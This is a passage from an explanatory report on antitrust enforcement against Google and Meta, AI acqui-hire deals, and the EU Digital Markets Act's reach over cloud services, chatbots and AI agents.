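These numbers come from different models, and Mehta found the 31% too speculative. The Allcott study, an economic analysis of desktop search, may also understate the value of data on phones, where Bing is much weaker, and for search engines smaller than Bing. Even so, the estimates suggest that the remedies he refused would have moved more users than the data sharing he ordered. But moving more users is not always better for them. The same study found that making Bing the default would leave many people much worse off, with a search engine they liked less.

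AI made Mehta more willing to leave the payments in place. No witness at the liability trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have looked up on a search engine, and hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI products. Mehta hoped companies with this much money could bid for distribution if they developed something better than Google. He knew this was a forecast, since no rival had yet taken market share from Google and chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. He therefore said he would reconsider a payment ban, or a milder measure, if the other remedies did not substantially restore competition.

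The judge's reasons for letting Google keep Chrome had much less to do with AI. They concerned causation, the limits of the case and the difficulty of separating the browser from Google, so they would apply even if chatbots failed to compete.

The prospect of AI competition also made parts of the judgment stricter. Google argued that the rules for its AI products should be narrower than those for search, because the liability ruling had not concerned AI. Mehta largely disagreed, since he wanted to stop Google from using its position in search to win the market for chatbots. Google therefore cannot make its payments for search depend on a phone maker installing Gemini. It can still pay for Gemini to be the default if the contract leaves room for competitors and does not tie the payments to keeping Gemini in place for more than a year.

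### The two appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to pause the data-sharing and syndication duties during the appeal. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, argued that people use Google because they want to. Apple and Mozilla had testified that they chose it for its quality. In its October brief, Google wrote that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

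The trial judge acknowledged that Google's search engine is good. The dispute is over whether Google's exclusive contracts also kept rivals from becoming as good. Apple's preference for the best search engine available today is weak evidence on that question, because the contracts helped determine which search engines could improve.

Google also objects to giving search data to its rivals, which under the judgment may include AI companies. Mulholland said sharing the data would endanger users' privacy, and that access to Google's data and results would discourage competitors from building their own products. The limits on syndication partly address the second concern, because a competitor must handle a growing share of queries without Google's results.

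The Justice Department and the states filed appeals on 3 February 2026. They want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". A one-year limit makes Google bid for defaults more often but does not give anyone else the money to outbid it.

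The Justice Department and Google both asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not heard argument by 5 December.

### Gemini as a test of the remedy

On 12 January 2026, five weeks after the final judgment, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Apple's voice assistant, Siri. Apple pays $1 billion for this, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026). The group campaigns for stricter antitrust enforcement and has asked the appeal court to ban default payments for search and AI.

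Google's supporters see the deal as evidence of merit, since Apple pays for Gemini rather than being paid to take it. The American Economic Liberties Project replies that Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year for search, so a net $19 billion or so still flows from Google to Apple. It suspects that Google is in effect subsidising Apple's use of Gemini, but that remains an inference. The search payments began long before the Gemini deal, and the judgment forbids Google to make one conditional on the other. Apple's internal comparison of Gemini with competing models would be the best evidence. If Gemini was clearly better or cheaper, Apple had a good reason to choose it regardless of what Google paid for search.

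The American Economic Liberties Project reported in August 2026 that Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market had risen from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30%. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users, close to ChatGPT's 1 billion. The group attributes the growth to the profits, data and distribution that Google gained from search. Google could answer that a market in which shares change this fast is competitive. ChatGPT reached a billion users even though OpenAI owned neither a major phone operating system nor a leading browser.

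Mehta's decision depended more directly on whether AI would weaken Google's hold on search. So far the evidence is against him. According to the American Economic Liberties Project, Google's share of American search showed no sign of shrinking in the six months after the contract restrictions took effect. But six months is a short time, and one-year contracts signed under the new rules would not come up for renewal until 2027.

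In another brief, the technology policy specialists Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali dispute that AI companies are independent of Google. According to the advertising news site PPC Land (2026), they argue that money from search paid for much of Google's early AI research, including its $650 million purchase of the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Google also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and OpenAI has begun using Google's cloud. If one of these companies took users from Gemini, Google would still earn money from it as a supplier. However, Google has only 15% of cloud revenue, which does not give it control of that market.

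### The advertising case

When someone opens a news website, a program called a publisher ad server decides which advert to show. It can offer the space to several ad exchanges, which collect bids from advertisers. Google owned a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. It also ran Google Ads, which many advertisers use to buy space. On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and exchanges. Google had 91% of the ad server market. The government failed to prove a third monopoly, in advertiser ad networks.

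Google used its position to give AdX advantages in the auctions. "First look" let AdX buy a space before other exchanges could bid, and "last look" let it bid after learning the best competing offer. Suppose other exchanges bid up to $2 for a space that an advertiser using AdX values at $3. Without knowing their bids, the advertiser might offer $2.80. With last look, a bid of $2.01 wins, and the website gets 79 cents less. From 2019, Google also stopped websites from setting different minimum prices for different buyers, so they could no longer set a higher minimum for Google to give its competitors a better chance.

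The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year and publish the code that picks the winning advert in DFP. If competition had not returned after three years, Google might also have had to sell the rest of DFP. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) argued that rules of conduct would require Google to act against its own interests, inside algorithms that outsiders cannot easily inspect. All but one of the witnesses from other companies in the industry said that competition would not return while Google owned both AdX and DFP. The exception was the head of wikiHow, a website that received 10 to 15% of its revenue from a licensing deal with Google. Some of the other witnesses' companies compete with Google and would gain from a sale.

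Brinkema refused to order a sale on 2 September 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported four reasons:

- There was no obvious buyer, and a purchase by Microsoft would raise antitrust questions of its own.
- A sale would take three to five years, and nobody could predict the market that far ahead.
- Appeals would delay any benefit for years.
- Disrupting DFP could harm small websites that use it for free.

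The court kept the judge's opinion sealed for two weeks while both sides checked it for confidential information. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that observers thought the unsealed ruling showed how difficult it is, legally and practically, to break up technology companies.

Her order bans first look and last look for the advertising space covered by the case. Google must pass AdX's bids to competing ad servers in real time, so a website can leave DFP without losing access to Google's advertisers. Websites can again set different minimum prices for different bidders. PPC Land reported that enforcement could begin within a year, well before a sale would have been complete.

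These rules address what Google did, but Google still owns both products and can rewrite their code. It could give AdX a new advantage through a small change in how the auction handles speed or data, and competitors would have to notice the change before they could challenge it. AI agents make such changes easier to write. They could also help competitors and monitors test the auctions continuously, if the monitors get enough access to the code and bidding records.

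Google had hoped that AI would help its case here too, as evidence of a fast-changing market. But the Justice Department argued in its brief that AI had produced no substitute for an ad server or exchange, and that AI answers were taking visitors away from the websites that sell advertising. A randomised trial described by PPC Land supports the second point. Among 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers, clicks on ordinary results leading to other websites fell by 39.8% when Google showed an AI summary. Even if AI changes advertising quickly, it may weaken Google less than it weakens the websites that need competition between exchanges.

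The Justice Department praised the remedies but left open the possibility of appealing the court's refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has appealed, and it wants to pause a New York trial in which publishers are suing it. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over much of the same conduct. Google offered the Commission promises similar to the rules that Brinkema later imposed, but the Commission has not ruled out a breakup.

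### Years to a remedy, and the record on breakups

| Case | Complaint | Liability ruling | Remedy | Complaint to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | October 2020 | August 2024 | Final judgment, December 2025 | 5 years, 1 month |
| Advertising | January 2023 | April 2025 | Ruling, September 2026 | 3 years, 7 months |

The appeals will add to these times. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, two years after the search complaint, and by the time Mehta chose a remedy, ChatGPT had changed what he needed to protect. The advertising case moved faster, but Brinkema still cited the delay from further appeals as a reason not to order a sale. A company that can afford to appeal every decision can therefore make a judge less willing to order a breakup.

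American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, by Law360's count. In the two Google cases, the government proved illegal monopolies but did not win an order forcing Google to sell part of its business. In the third, the Federal Trade Commission lost its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and has appealed. Monopolisation trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

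## Meta: the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and the AI deals that followed

In April 2012 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app less than two years old, and in February 2014 it agreed to buy the messaging app WhatsApp. Both apps had very few employees for their number of users.

| | Instagram (2012) | WhatsApp (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced price | $1 billion | $19 billion |
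| Users | about 30 million | about 450 million a month |
| Employees | about 13 | about 55 |
| Price per user | $33 | $42 |
| Price per employee | $77 million | $345 million |

Facebook had about 3,200 employees and almost 850 million monthly users at the end of 2011. Instagram managed with 13 people because it rented servers from Amazon, built on free software and reached users through Apple's app store. WhatsApp found people's friends through the numbers already stored in their phones, so it did not have to build a network from nothing. Having few engineers therefore no longer kept small companies from challenging Facebook, long before AI agents could write software.

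The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit group, cites an email in which Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed that buying Instagram would "neutralize a potential competitor".

A sale like this can benefit both sides. Suppose an established network earns $10 billion a year alone, but would earn $6 billion against an independent newcomer that earned $2 billion. The newcomer's owners gain from any offer worth more than $2 billion a year, and the established firm gains by paying anything less than the $4 billion a year it would lose to competition. Cheaper software labour doesn't remove the gap between those two amounts. It could make the strategy fail by producing more challengers than one firm can buy, but network effects limit how many grow large enough to threaten the established firm.

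The American Antitrust Institute treats the purchases as evidence of monopoly power, because removing one or two rivals is worth billions only if few others can take their place. But a buyer may also pay a high price because it expects to improve the product, and Meta says its purchases benefited consumers.

### Why merger reviewers let the purchases through

The FTC investigated the Instagram purchase and closed the inquiry in August 2012 without action. Instagram had no revenue, so the purchase added nothing to the usual index of market concentration. To block it, the FTC would have had to persuade a court that a photo app was likely to become a serious rival to Facebook. The FTC let the WhatsApp purchase proceed in 2014, with a warning to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises.

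Instagram's lack of revenue kept the purchase below the threshold for review by the European Commission. Britain's Office of Fair Trading reviewed it and saw little prospect of Instagram competing with Facebook for advertising. The WhatsApp purchase was also below the EU threshold, but three member states had the power to review it, and Facebook asked the Commission to do so instead. The Commission cleared the deal in October 2014. It reasoned that people often kept several messaging apps on one phone and could switch easily, and that WhatsApp and Facebook's own Messenger were not close competitors.

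Facebook had also told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would link them. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information, but left the clearance in place. Germany changed its law that year so that its competition authority could review purchases worth more than €400 million even when the company being bought had little revenue.

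U.S. clearance of a merger doesn't prevent a later lawsuit. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, eight years after the Instagram purchase. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) calls this "regulator's remorse".

### Boasberg's ruling

The FTC claimed that Meta had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC defined this market as apps for keeping up with friends and family: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard more than six weeks of testimony in the spring of 2025 and ruled for Meta on 18 November. He found that Meta had no monopoly, so he did not decide whether the purchases were anticompetitive.

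The outcome depended largely on the date at which Boasberg measured Meta's power. The FTC had sued under a law that lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Because that wording is in the present tense, Boasberg concluded that the FTC had to prove Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial, though he accepted that personal social networking might have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020.

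By 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. They spent most of the rest on short videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm. TikTok had made this format popular after entering the United States in 2018, and Meta copied it with Reels in 2020. The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts because users had nowhere else to go. But when Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, the time they spent on the app hardly changed. Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than a control group without it.

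To decide which apps belonged in the market, Boasberg asked whether a single owner of Facebook and Instagram could profitably make them about 5% worse, for example by adding advertisements. If enough users would move to TikTok to make this unprofitable, TikTok belonged in the market too. This adapts the usual test of a 5% price rise to free products.

He gave most weight to an experiment by Meta's expert, the economist John List. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. The paid group cut its use by about two-thirds. List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of the person's phone time. An app with 10% of someone's phone time before the experiment and 27% of the freed time would score 2.7. A score well above 1 suggests that people use the app as a substitute for Facebook or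 Instagram.

| Where the time went | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The FTC put Snapchat in the market and left TikTok out, although TikTok scored higher in both groups.

Use of Facebook and Instagram also rose when TikTok was unavailable. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of similar countries without a ban, Facebook use had not changed and Instagram use had risen by about 25%. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58 to 72% more than on earlier weekends.

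With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta accounted for around 30% of the time people spent in the market. Boasberg thought it was debatable whether YouTube belonged in the market, but even without YouTube, the FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54%, down from an estimated 58% in 2022. Courts have usually inferred a monopoly only from shares of at least 65 to 75%.

The FTC also offered direct evidence, arguing in a post-trial brief (FTC, 2025) that Meta had tripled the number of ads it showed American users without a material drop in use, and had earned enormous profits. Boasberg answered that the ads had become more relevant and the apps had improved. He also noted that Meta's expected returns had risen as it moved from friends' posts to video, where even the FTC agreed it faced more competition. The American Antitrust Institute disagrees, arguing that if TikTok's arrival did not reduce Meta's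 profits, TikTok did little to constrain the part of the business that earned them. Profits alone can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show which users or features produced them.

### The appeal

The FTC filed notice of appeal on 20 January 2026. It mainly argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly at the time the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Texas, 27 other states and the District of Columbia have joined the case in support of the agency.

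A group of economists goes further in the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), arguing that the judge should have studied the market in which the purchases reduced competition, even if Meta now competes in others too. They also accuse him of the "cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court found that du Pont had no monopoly in cellophane because customers could switch to other wrapping materials. Du Pont's price was already two to seven times that of the other materials. A monopolist raises its price until further increases would drive away too many customers, so at that price even poor substitutes look like competitors. Likewise, if Meta had already shown users as many ads as they would tolerate, their willingness to leave over a few more would not prove that it lacked a monopoly.

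The American Antitrust Institute separately objects that the legal test concerns a small, lasting deterioration, while the experiments made the apps much more costly to use or removed them. People who lose an app have to do something else with their time. Boasberg acknowledged that no evidence in the record directly measured the response to a small change. He relied instead on the size of the shifts and the agreement among the different experiments. The experiments are good evidence that TikTok competes with Meta today, but they show little about how Instagram would have developed under another owner.

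In its August answer, Meta stressed that little of its service still fits the market the FTC defined. Posts from friends make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also disputes the FTC's reading of the law that lets it sue, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

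Most lawyers expect the FTC to lose its appeal, according to *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (Koenig, 2026). Appeals judges overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and Boasberg's view of the market rests mostly on such findings. The timing question is more promising for the FTC because it depends on the meaning of a statute, which appeals judges decide for themselves. Even winning on timing might not be enough, because TikTok already had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020, three months before the FTC sued. In October 2021, when Reels was still new, Meta's apps failed for several hours, and TikTok and YouTube picked up more of the extra use than Snapchat did.

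In early October, the FTC again asked for the case to go forward, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The appeal was still pending in early December. At best, the agency can realistically hope for a return to the trial court, which would then examine the 2020 market in 2027 or later.

### What each side learns from the case

Meta's supporters think the market corrected itself. TikTok entered in 2018, won more than 170 million American users and forced Meta to rebuild its products without a court order. Washington Legal Foundation's *FTC v. Meta* (2026) adds that unnecessary enforcement would deter people from creating new platforms. In one version of that argument, investors finance risky start-ups partly because a large company may buy them.

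The FTC's supporters reply that enforcement came too late to test this. The economists warn that a monopolist could now delay a case until its market changes, while it keeps collecting monopoly profits. It could also expand into a neighbouring market and then argue that the two are a single market.

TikTok's success shows that network effects could not protect Meta from every newcomer. But TikTok belonged to ByteDance, already a large Chinese company, and it succeeded by offering videos from strangers, which don't require a user's friends to join. Its success is weak evidence that Instagram, with 13 employees, could have competed with Facebook in its own business and stayed independent. TikTok also didn't arrive until six years after the Instagram purchase. The FTC was partly to blame for acting so late, since it could have challenged both purchases when they happened. Meta still owns both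 apps, and WhatsApp's terms for rival AI assistants have since led to a separate competition dispute.

### AI deals without a merger

Large technology companies have since found ways to obtain a start-up's people and technology without buying the start-up. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before large purchases of voting shares or assets, and then to wait before completing them. Hiring a start-up's employees does not require notification. Buying shares without voting rights generally does not either, nor does taking a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license the same technology to others. The authorities can still challenge such a deal under competition law, but they may learn of it only after the staff have moved.

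Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024, when it hired two of the founders of Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the company's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection continued as a company but shifted from its chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that a team and its know-how could count as a business, which made the Inflection deal a merger under British law. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's turnover was too low for EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine it anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer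 deals they had no power to review themselves. The FTC reportedly opened an inquiry too.

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. OpenAI then ended its work with Scale, and Google, another large customer, reportedly planned to do the same. Even a non-voting stake can change a market, because rivals may not want to depend on a supplier in which a competitor owns a large stake.

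In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. The reported price was $20 billion, slightly more than Facebook had offered for WhatsApp. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff joined Nvidia, while Groq kept its name and its cloud service. The licence is non-exclusive, so another chipmaker could in principle license the same technology, but it would have to develop it without the engineers who know it best.

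Minority stakes raise a similar problem even when no staff move. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and became its main cloud supplier. The British authority found in September 2024 that it could not review the partnership because Anthropic's British turnover and market share were too small. Facebook's purchase of Instagram had escaped EU review in 2012 for much the same reason. In a January 2025 study of such partnerships, FTC staff found that some cloud companies had gained rights to be consulted on important decisions, and that AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

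In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would examine whether companies were using hiring deals to avoid merger review. Some hiring deals give the agency even less to examine. In February OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, who had built the popular AI agent OpenClaw largely on his own. The software was already free for anyone to use and was to be transferred to a foundation.

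Founders and investors can benefit from these deals when a start-up is running out of money, and a licence may keep useful technology from disappearing. If companies had to notify authorities before paying large sums to license a start-up's technology and hire its key staff, authorities could examine such deals in advance without banning them. Intervening afterwards would be much harder, because a court can order Meta to sell Instagram but cannot order engineers to return to their old employer.

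## The Digital Markets Act: rules that apply before a violation is proved

The FTC sued Meta eight years after Facebook bought Instagram, and it lost largely because the market had changed by the time of the trial. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, is an attempt to act earlier. It sets duties and bans in advance for gatekeepers, the companies that other businesses must go through to reach users. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, still has to prove that a gatekeeper broke a rule before fining it. But unlike an authority in an antitrust case, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the conduct harmed competition.

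### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act covers ten kinds of "core platform service": search engines, browsers, operating systems, social networks, video sharing, messaging, virtual assistants, cloud computing, online advertising, and intermediation services such as app stores and marketplaces. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, sets out the thresholds for a company that offers one of them:

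1. It had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
2. The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 business users a year.
3. The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets all three thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. Once designated, the company has six months to comply. A company can argue that a service is not an important gateway despite its size. The Commission accepted this argument for Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because email runs on open standards. The Commission can also designate a service that misses the thresholds, but only after a market investigation.

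The duties took effect for the first gatekeepers in March 2024. By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026). The gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

The American case against Meta was decided on whether TikTok competed with Facebook and Instagram. That question does not matter under Europe's Digital Markets Act, because all three are designated services and the rules apply to them whether or not they belong to the same market.

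### The main duties and bans

Many of the rules cover conduct that authorities had previously examined one company at a time:

| Earlier conduct | Rule for gatekeepers |
|---|---|
| Microsoft stopped PC makers from removing Internet Explorer | Users can uninstall non-essential apps |
| Google secured default placement for its search engine | Users can change defaults easily, and see a list of alternatives |
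| Google collected far more search data than its rivals | Google must share anonymised search data on fair terms |
| Microsoft withheld a Windows interface from Netscape | Operating-system owners must give other developers free, effective access to system features |
| Facebook linked WhatsApp accounts to its own | No combining of personal data across services without consent |

Gatekeepers also may not rank their own services above rivals' similar services, or use their business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. The Act does not ban payments for default placement, although the US government's economist expected such a ban to move more users away from Google than any other remedy.

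The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat violation. If a company breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can order structural remedies or temporarily ban it from buying other companies. Gatekeepers must also report planned purchases of digital businesses, even those too small for merger review. The Commission would know in advance about a purchase like Facebook's of Instagram, but the Act does not give it the power to block one.

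The self-preferencing cases against Google show how much time advance rules can save. The European Commission opened a competition case over Google's shopping results in November 2010 and fined the company in June 2017, six years and seven months later. It began investigating Google's search rankings under the DMA in March 2024 and reached a decision in July 2026, after two years and four months. *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google still favoured its own services, including those for shopping, flights, trains and hotels. Even this faster procedure took more than twice the Act's 12-month target for such decisions.

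### What enforcement has achieved

The Commission has fined three companies. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) gives the amounts:

| Date | Company | Violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | Restricted how app developers could direct users to cheaper offers outside the App Store | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta | Made users accept the combining of their data for ads or pay a subscription | €200 million |
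| July 2026 | Google | Favoured its own services in search results | €460 million |
| July 2026 | Google | Stopped developers from directing users to cheaper offers outside Google Play | €430 million |

Google's fines total about $1.02 billion, roughly a quarter of 1% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $400 billion. The order that came with them is a bigger threat. Google had 60 days to end both practices, and the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. For Alphabet that is about $55 million a day, which would add up to more than the original fines in less than three weeks.

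Apple and Meta both appealed and changed their products. Apple let developers promote outside offers but introduced a new set of fees. In April 2026, a year after the fine, the European Commission was still assessing Apple's revised terms, according to a staff paper published with its review. Meta has offered a third option since January 2026, a free version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised advertising.

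People have used their new choices about data more than those about products. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse to let the company combine their data, and on some consent screens up to 90% refuse. Users can refuse with one click and keep the service.

Switching products takes more effort, and the evidence that people do it is weaker. Mozilla reported that the number of daily Firefox users on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France. Aloha, a small browser company, reported 250% growth in new users. Both companies benefit from the rules, and both started from a low base. A browser that doubled its share from 1% to 2% would have grown quickly but taken little of the market from Apple and Google.

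Before the Act, Apple's App Store was the only app store on the iPhone. At least five others now operate there, including one from Epic Games, though the staff paper says public data on their use are hard to obtain. One developer reported that 65% of people who tried to install its store gave up before finishing. Apple simplified the process in July 2025, only after the Commission had told it that the old one probably broke the rules, and the share who gave up fell to 25%.

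Access to operating systems has improved unevenly. Apple received 102 requests from developers between May and December 2025 and reported releasing solutions for 22 requests. By March 2026, Google had received 57 public requests and released nothing in response. In messaging, two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, can now exchange messages with WhatsApp users. A new messaging app therefore no longer has to persuade all of a user's friends to join.

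There is little sign of lower prices. An Apple-funded 2025 study by the consultancy Analysis Group found that developers who paid Apple lower commissions left their prices unchanged or raised them for about nine in ten products. Apple has an interest in that result, but it is plausible, since a developer without close competitors has no reason to pass on a saving.

### The critics' case

Apple says the Act makes its products worse. The company withheld its AI features from iPhones in the EU for about five months, arguing that the access rules could endanger users' security. During that time it offered the features on Macs in Europe, and the Mac's operating system is not a designated service, so the Act probably influenced the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether Apple needed the time for security work or wanted to turn users against the law.

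Gatekeepers also complain of high compliance costs. The Commission accepts that the costs exist but gives no total, and says they fall on a handful of very large companies. But other businesses lost visitors when Google changed its search results to comply. One trade association told the Commission that some retailers had lost 40 to 50% of their unpaid search traffic, and small hotels reported declines of 20 to 30% in web traffic or direct sales. Some of those visitors went to comparison and booking sites, a few of which belong to gatekeepers. The figures come from interested parties, but they suggest that a rule that stops Google favouring its own services can simply move power to another intermediary.

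Critics can also point out that market shares have hardly moved. Google still has around 90% of searches in Europe. The Act's defenders reply that two years is a short time and that gatekeepers have not fully complied. Both points are fair, but the Commission is partly responsible for the incomplete compliance. It did not open proceedings to specify how Google should share its search data until January 2026, almost two years after the duty took effect.

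The US government treats the Act as a trade barrier. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign rules and fines that target American technology companies. The White House called the April 2025 fines "a novel form of economic extortion". That December the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Spotify, SAP and Mistral as possible targets. Six of the seven gatekeepers and all three of the fined companies are American. The Commission continued to enforce the law, but the pressure may have kept the fines small.

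### The review and the cloud investigations

The Commission had to review the Act by 2026, and it concluded in April that the law was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. It gave priority to AI and cloud computing, the two subjects respondents raised most. The Commission was judging its own work, but Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, was less satisfied. He said the Act would be effective only if it was regularly updated for new technologies. The next review is due in 2029.

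The Act covered cloud computing from the beginning, but the first round of gatekeeper designations included no cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google said their cloud services fell short of the thresholds. Cloud providers sell mostly to businesses under large contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. For example, if a bank with 20 million customers runs its app on Amazon Web Services (AWS), those customers are users of the bank rather than of Amazon.

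In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure under its power to designate services below the thresholds. It designated both on 8 December 2026. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission describes them as the two largest cloud providers in the EU and says that proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave. It adds that heavy investment in AI reinforces their position. Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, reports that Amazon plans to appeal and that Microsoft objects to the omission of Google's cloud business. According to Kirkwood, AWS has about 28% of the world market, Azure 21% and Google 14%.

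The two companies have until June 2027 to comply. They will have to let users move their data continuously and will not be allowed to restrict switching between software services offered on their clouds. But lawmakers wrote few of the Act's duties with cloud computing in mind. A third investigation, due to finish around May 2027, is examining whether the duties deal adequately with bundling, poor interoperability and one-sided contracts. From January 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, abolishes fees for switching cloud providers.

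### Chatbots, agents and marketplaces for AI models

The Act has no category for generative AI, so the Commission has to fit each product into one of the existing ten.

A chatbot that searches the web can count as a search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on harmful content and transparency. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU. That is more than three times the DMA's user threshold, and OpenAI's valuation is far above the DMA's threshold of €75 billion. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature only in October 2024, so it cannot have three full years of qualifying user numbers before the end of 2027. The Commission could act sooner through a market investigation, but even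 then the search engine label might fit only part of the product. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the August designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information and not its conversation.

The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, in doing so, gives access to other services or controls devices. An AI agent fits this definition fairly well. The difficulty is again how the Act counts business users, which for virtual assistants are the developers who have made their products available through the assistant. An agent that books a hotel by operating the hotel's website like a human visitor needs no such arrangement, so it could influence millions of purchases and have almost no business users under the Act's count. The Commission has not yet designated any virtual assistant, though it is considering whether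 some AI services qualify. The French competition authority also examined agents as gateways in 2026.

A marketplace for AI models is an intermediation service only if businesses use it to sell to consumers. A store of AI apps inside a chatbot could therefore qualify, as Apple's App Store does. A catalogue from which software developers choose models would not qualify, because its customers are businesses, but the cloud rules may apply if it is part of AWS or Azure.

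Gatekeepers' own AI products come under the rules more easily. Microsoft, for example, now lets users set the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to open other companies' AI services. But the duties have gaps even for designated services. When Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Commission turned to ordinary competition law and sought interim measures, because the DMA did not cover the conduct.

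### Power that comes from supplying the model

Suppose a company sells access to its AI model to 5,000 software firms, whose products have 200 million users in Europe. It charges the firms €2 per user per year, so its European sales are €400 million. A high market value might still satisfy the size test, but the company has only 5,000 business users and may have no end users of its own. It misses both user thresholds, although a price rise or a change of terms would affect 200 million people.

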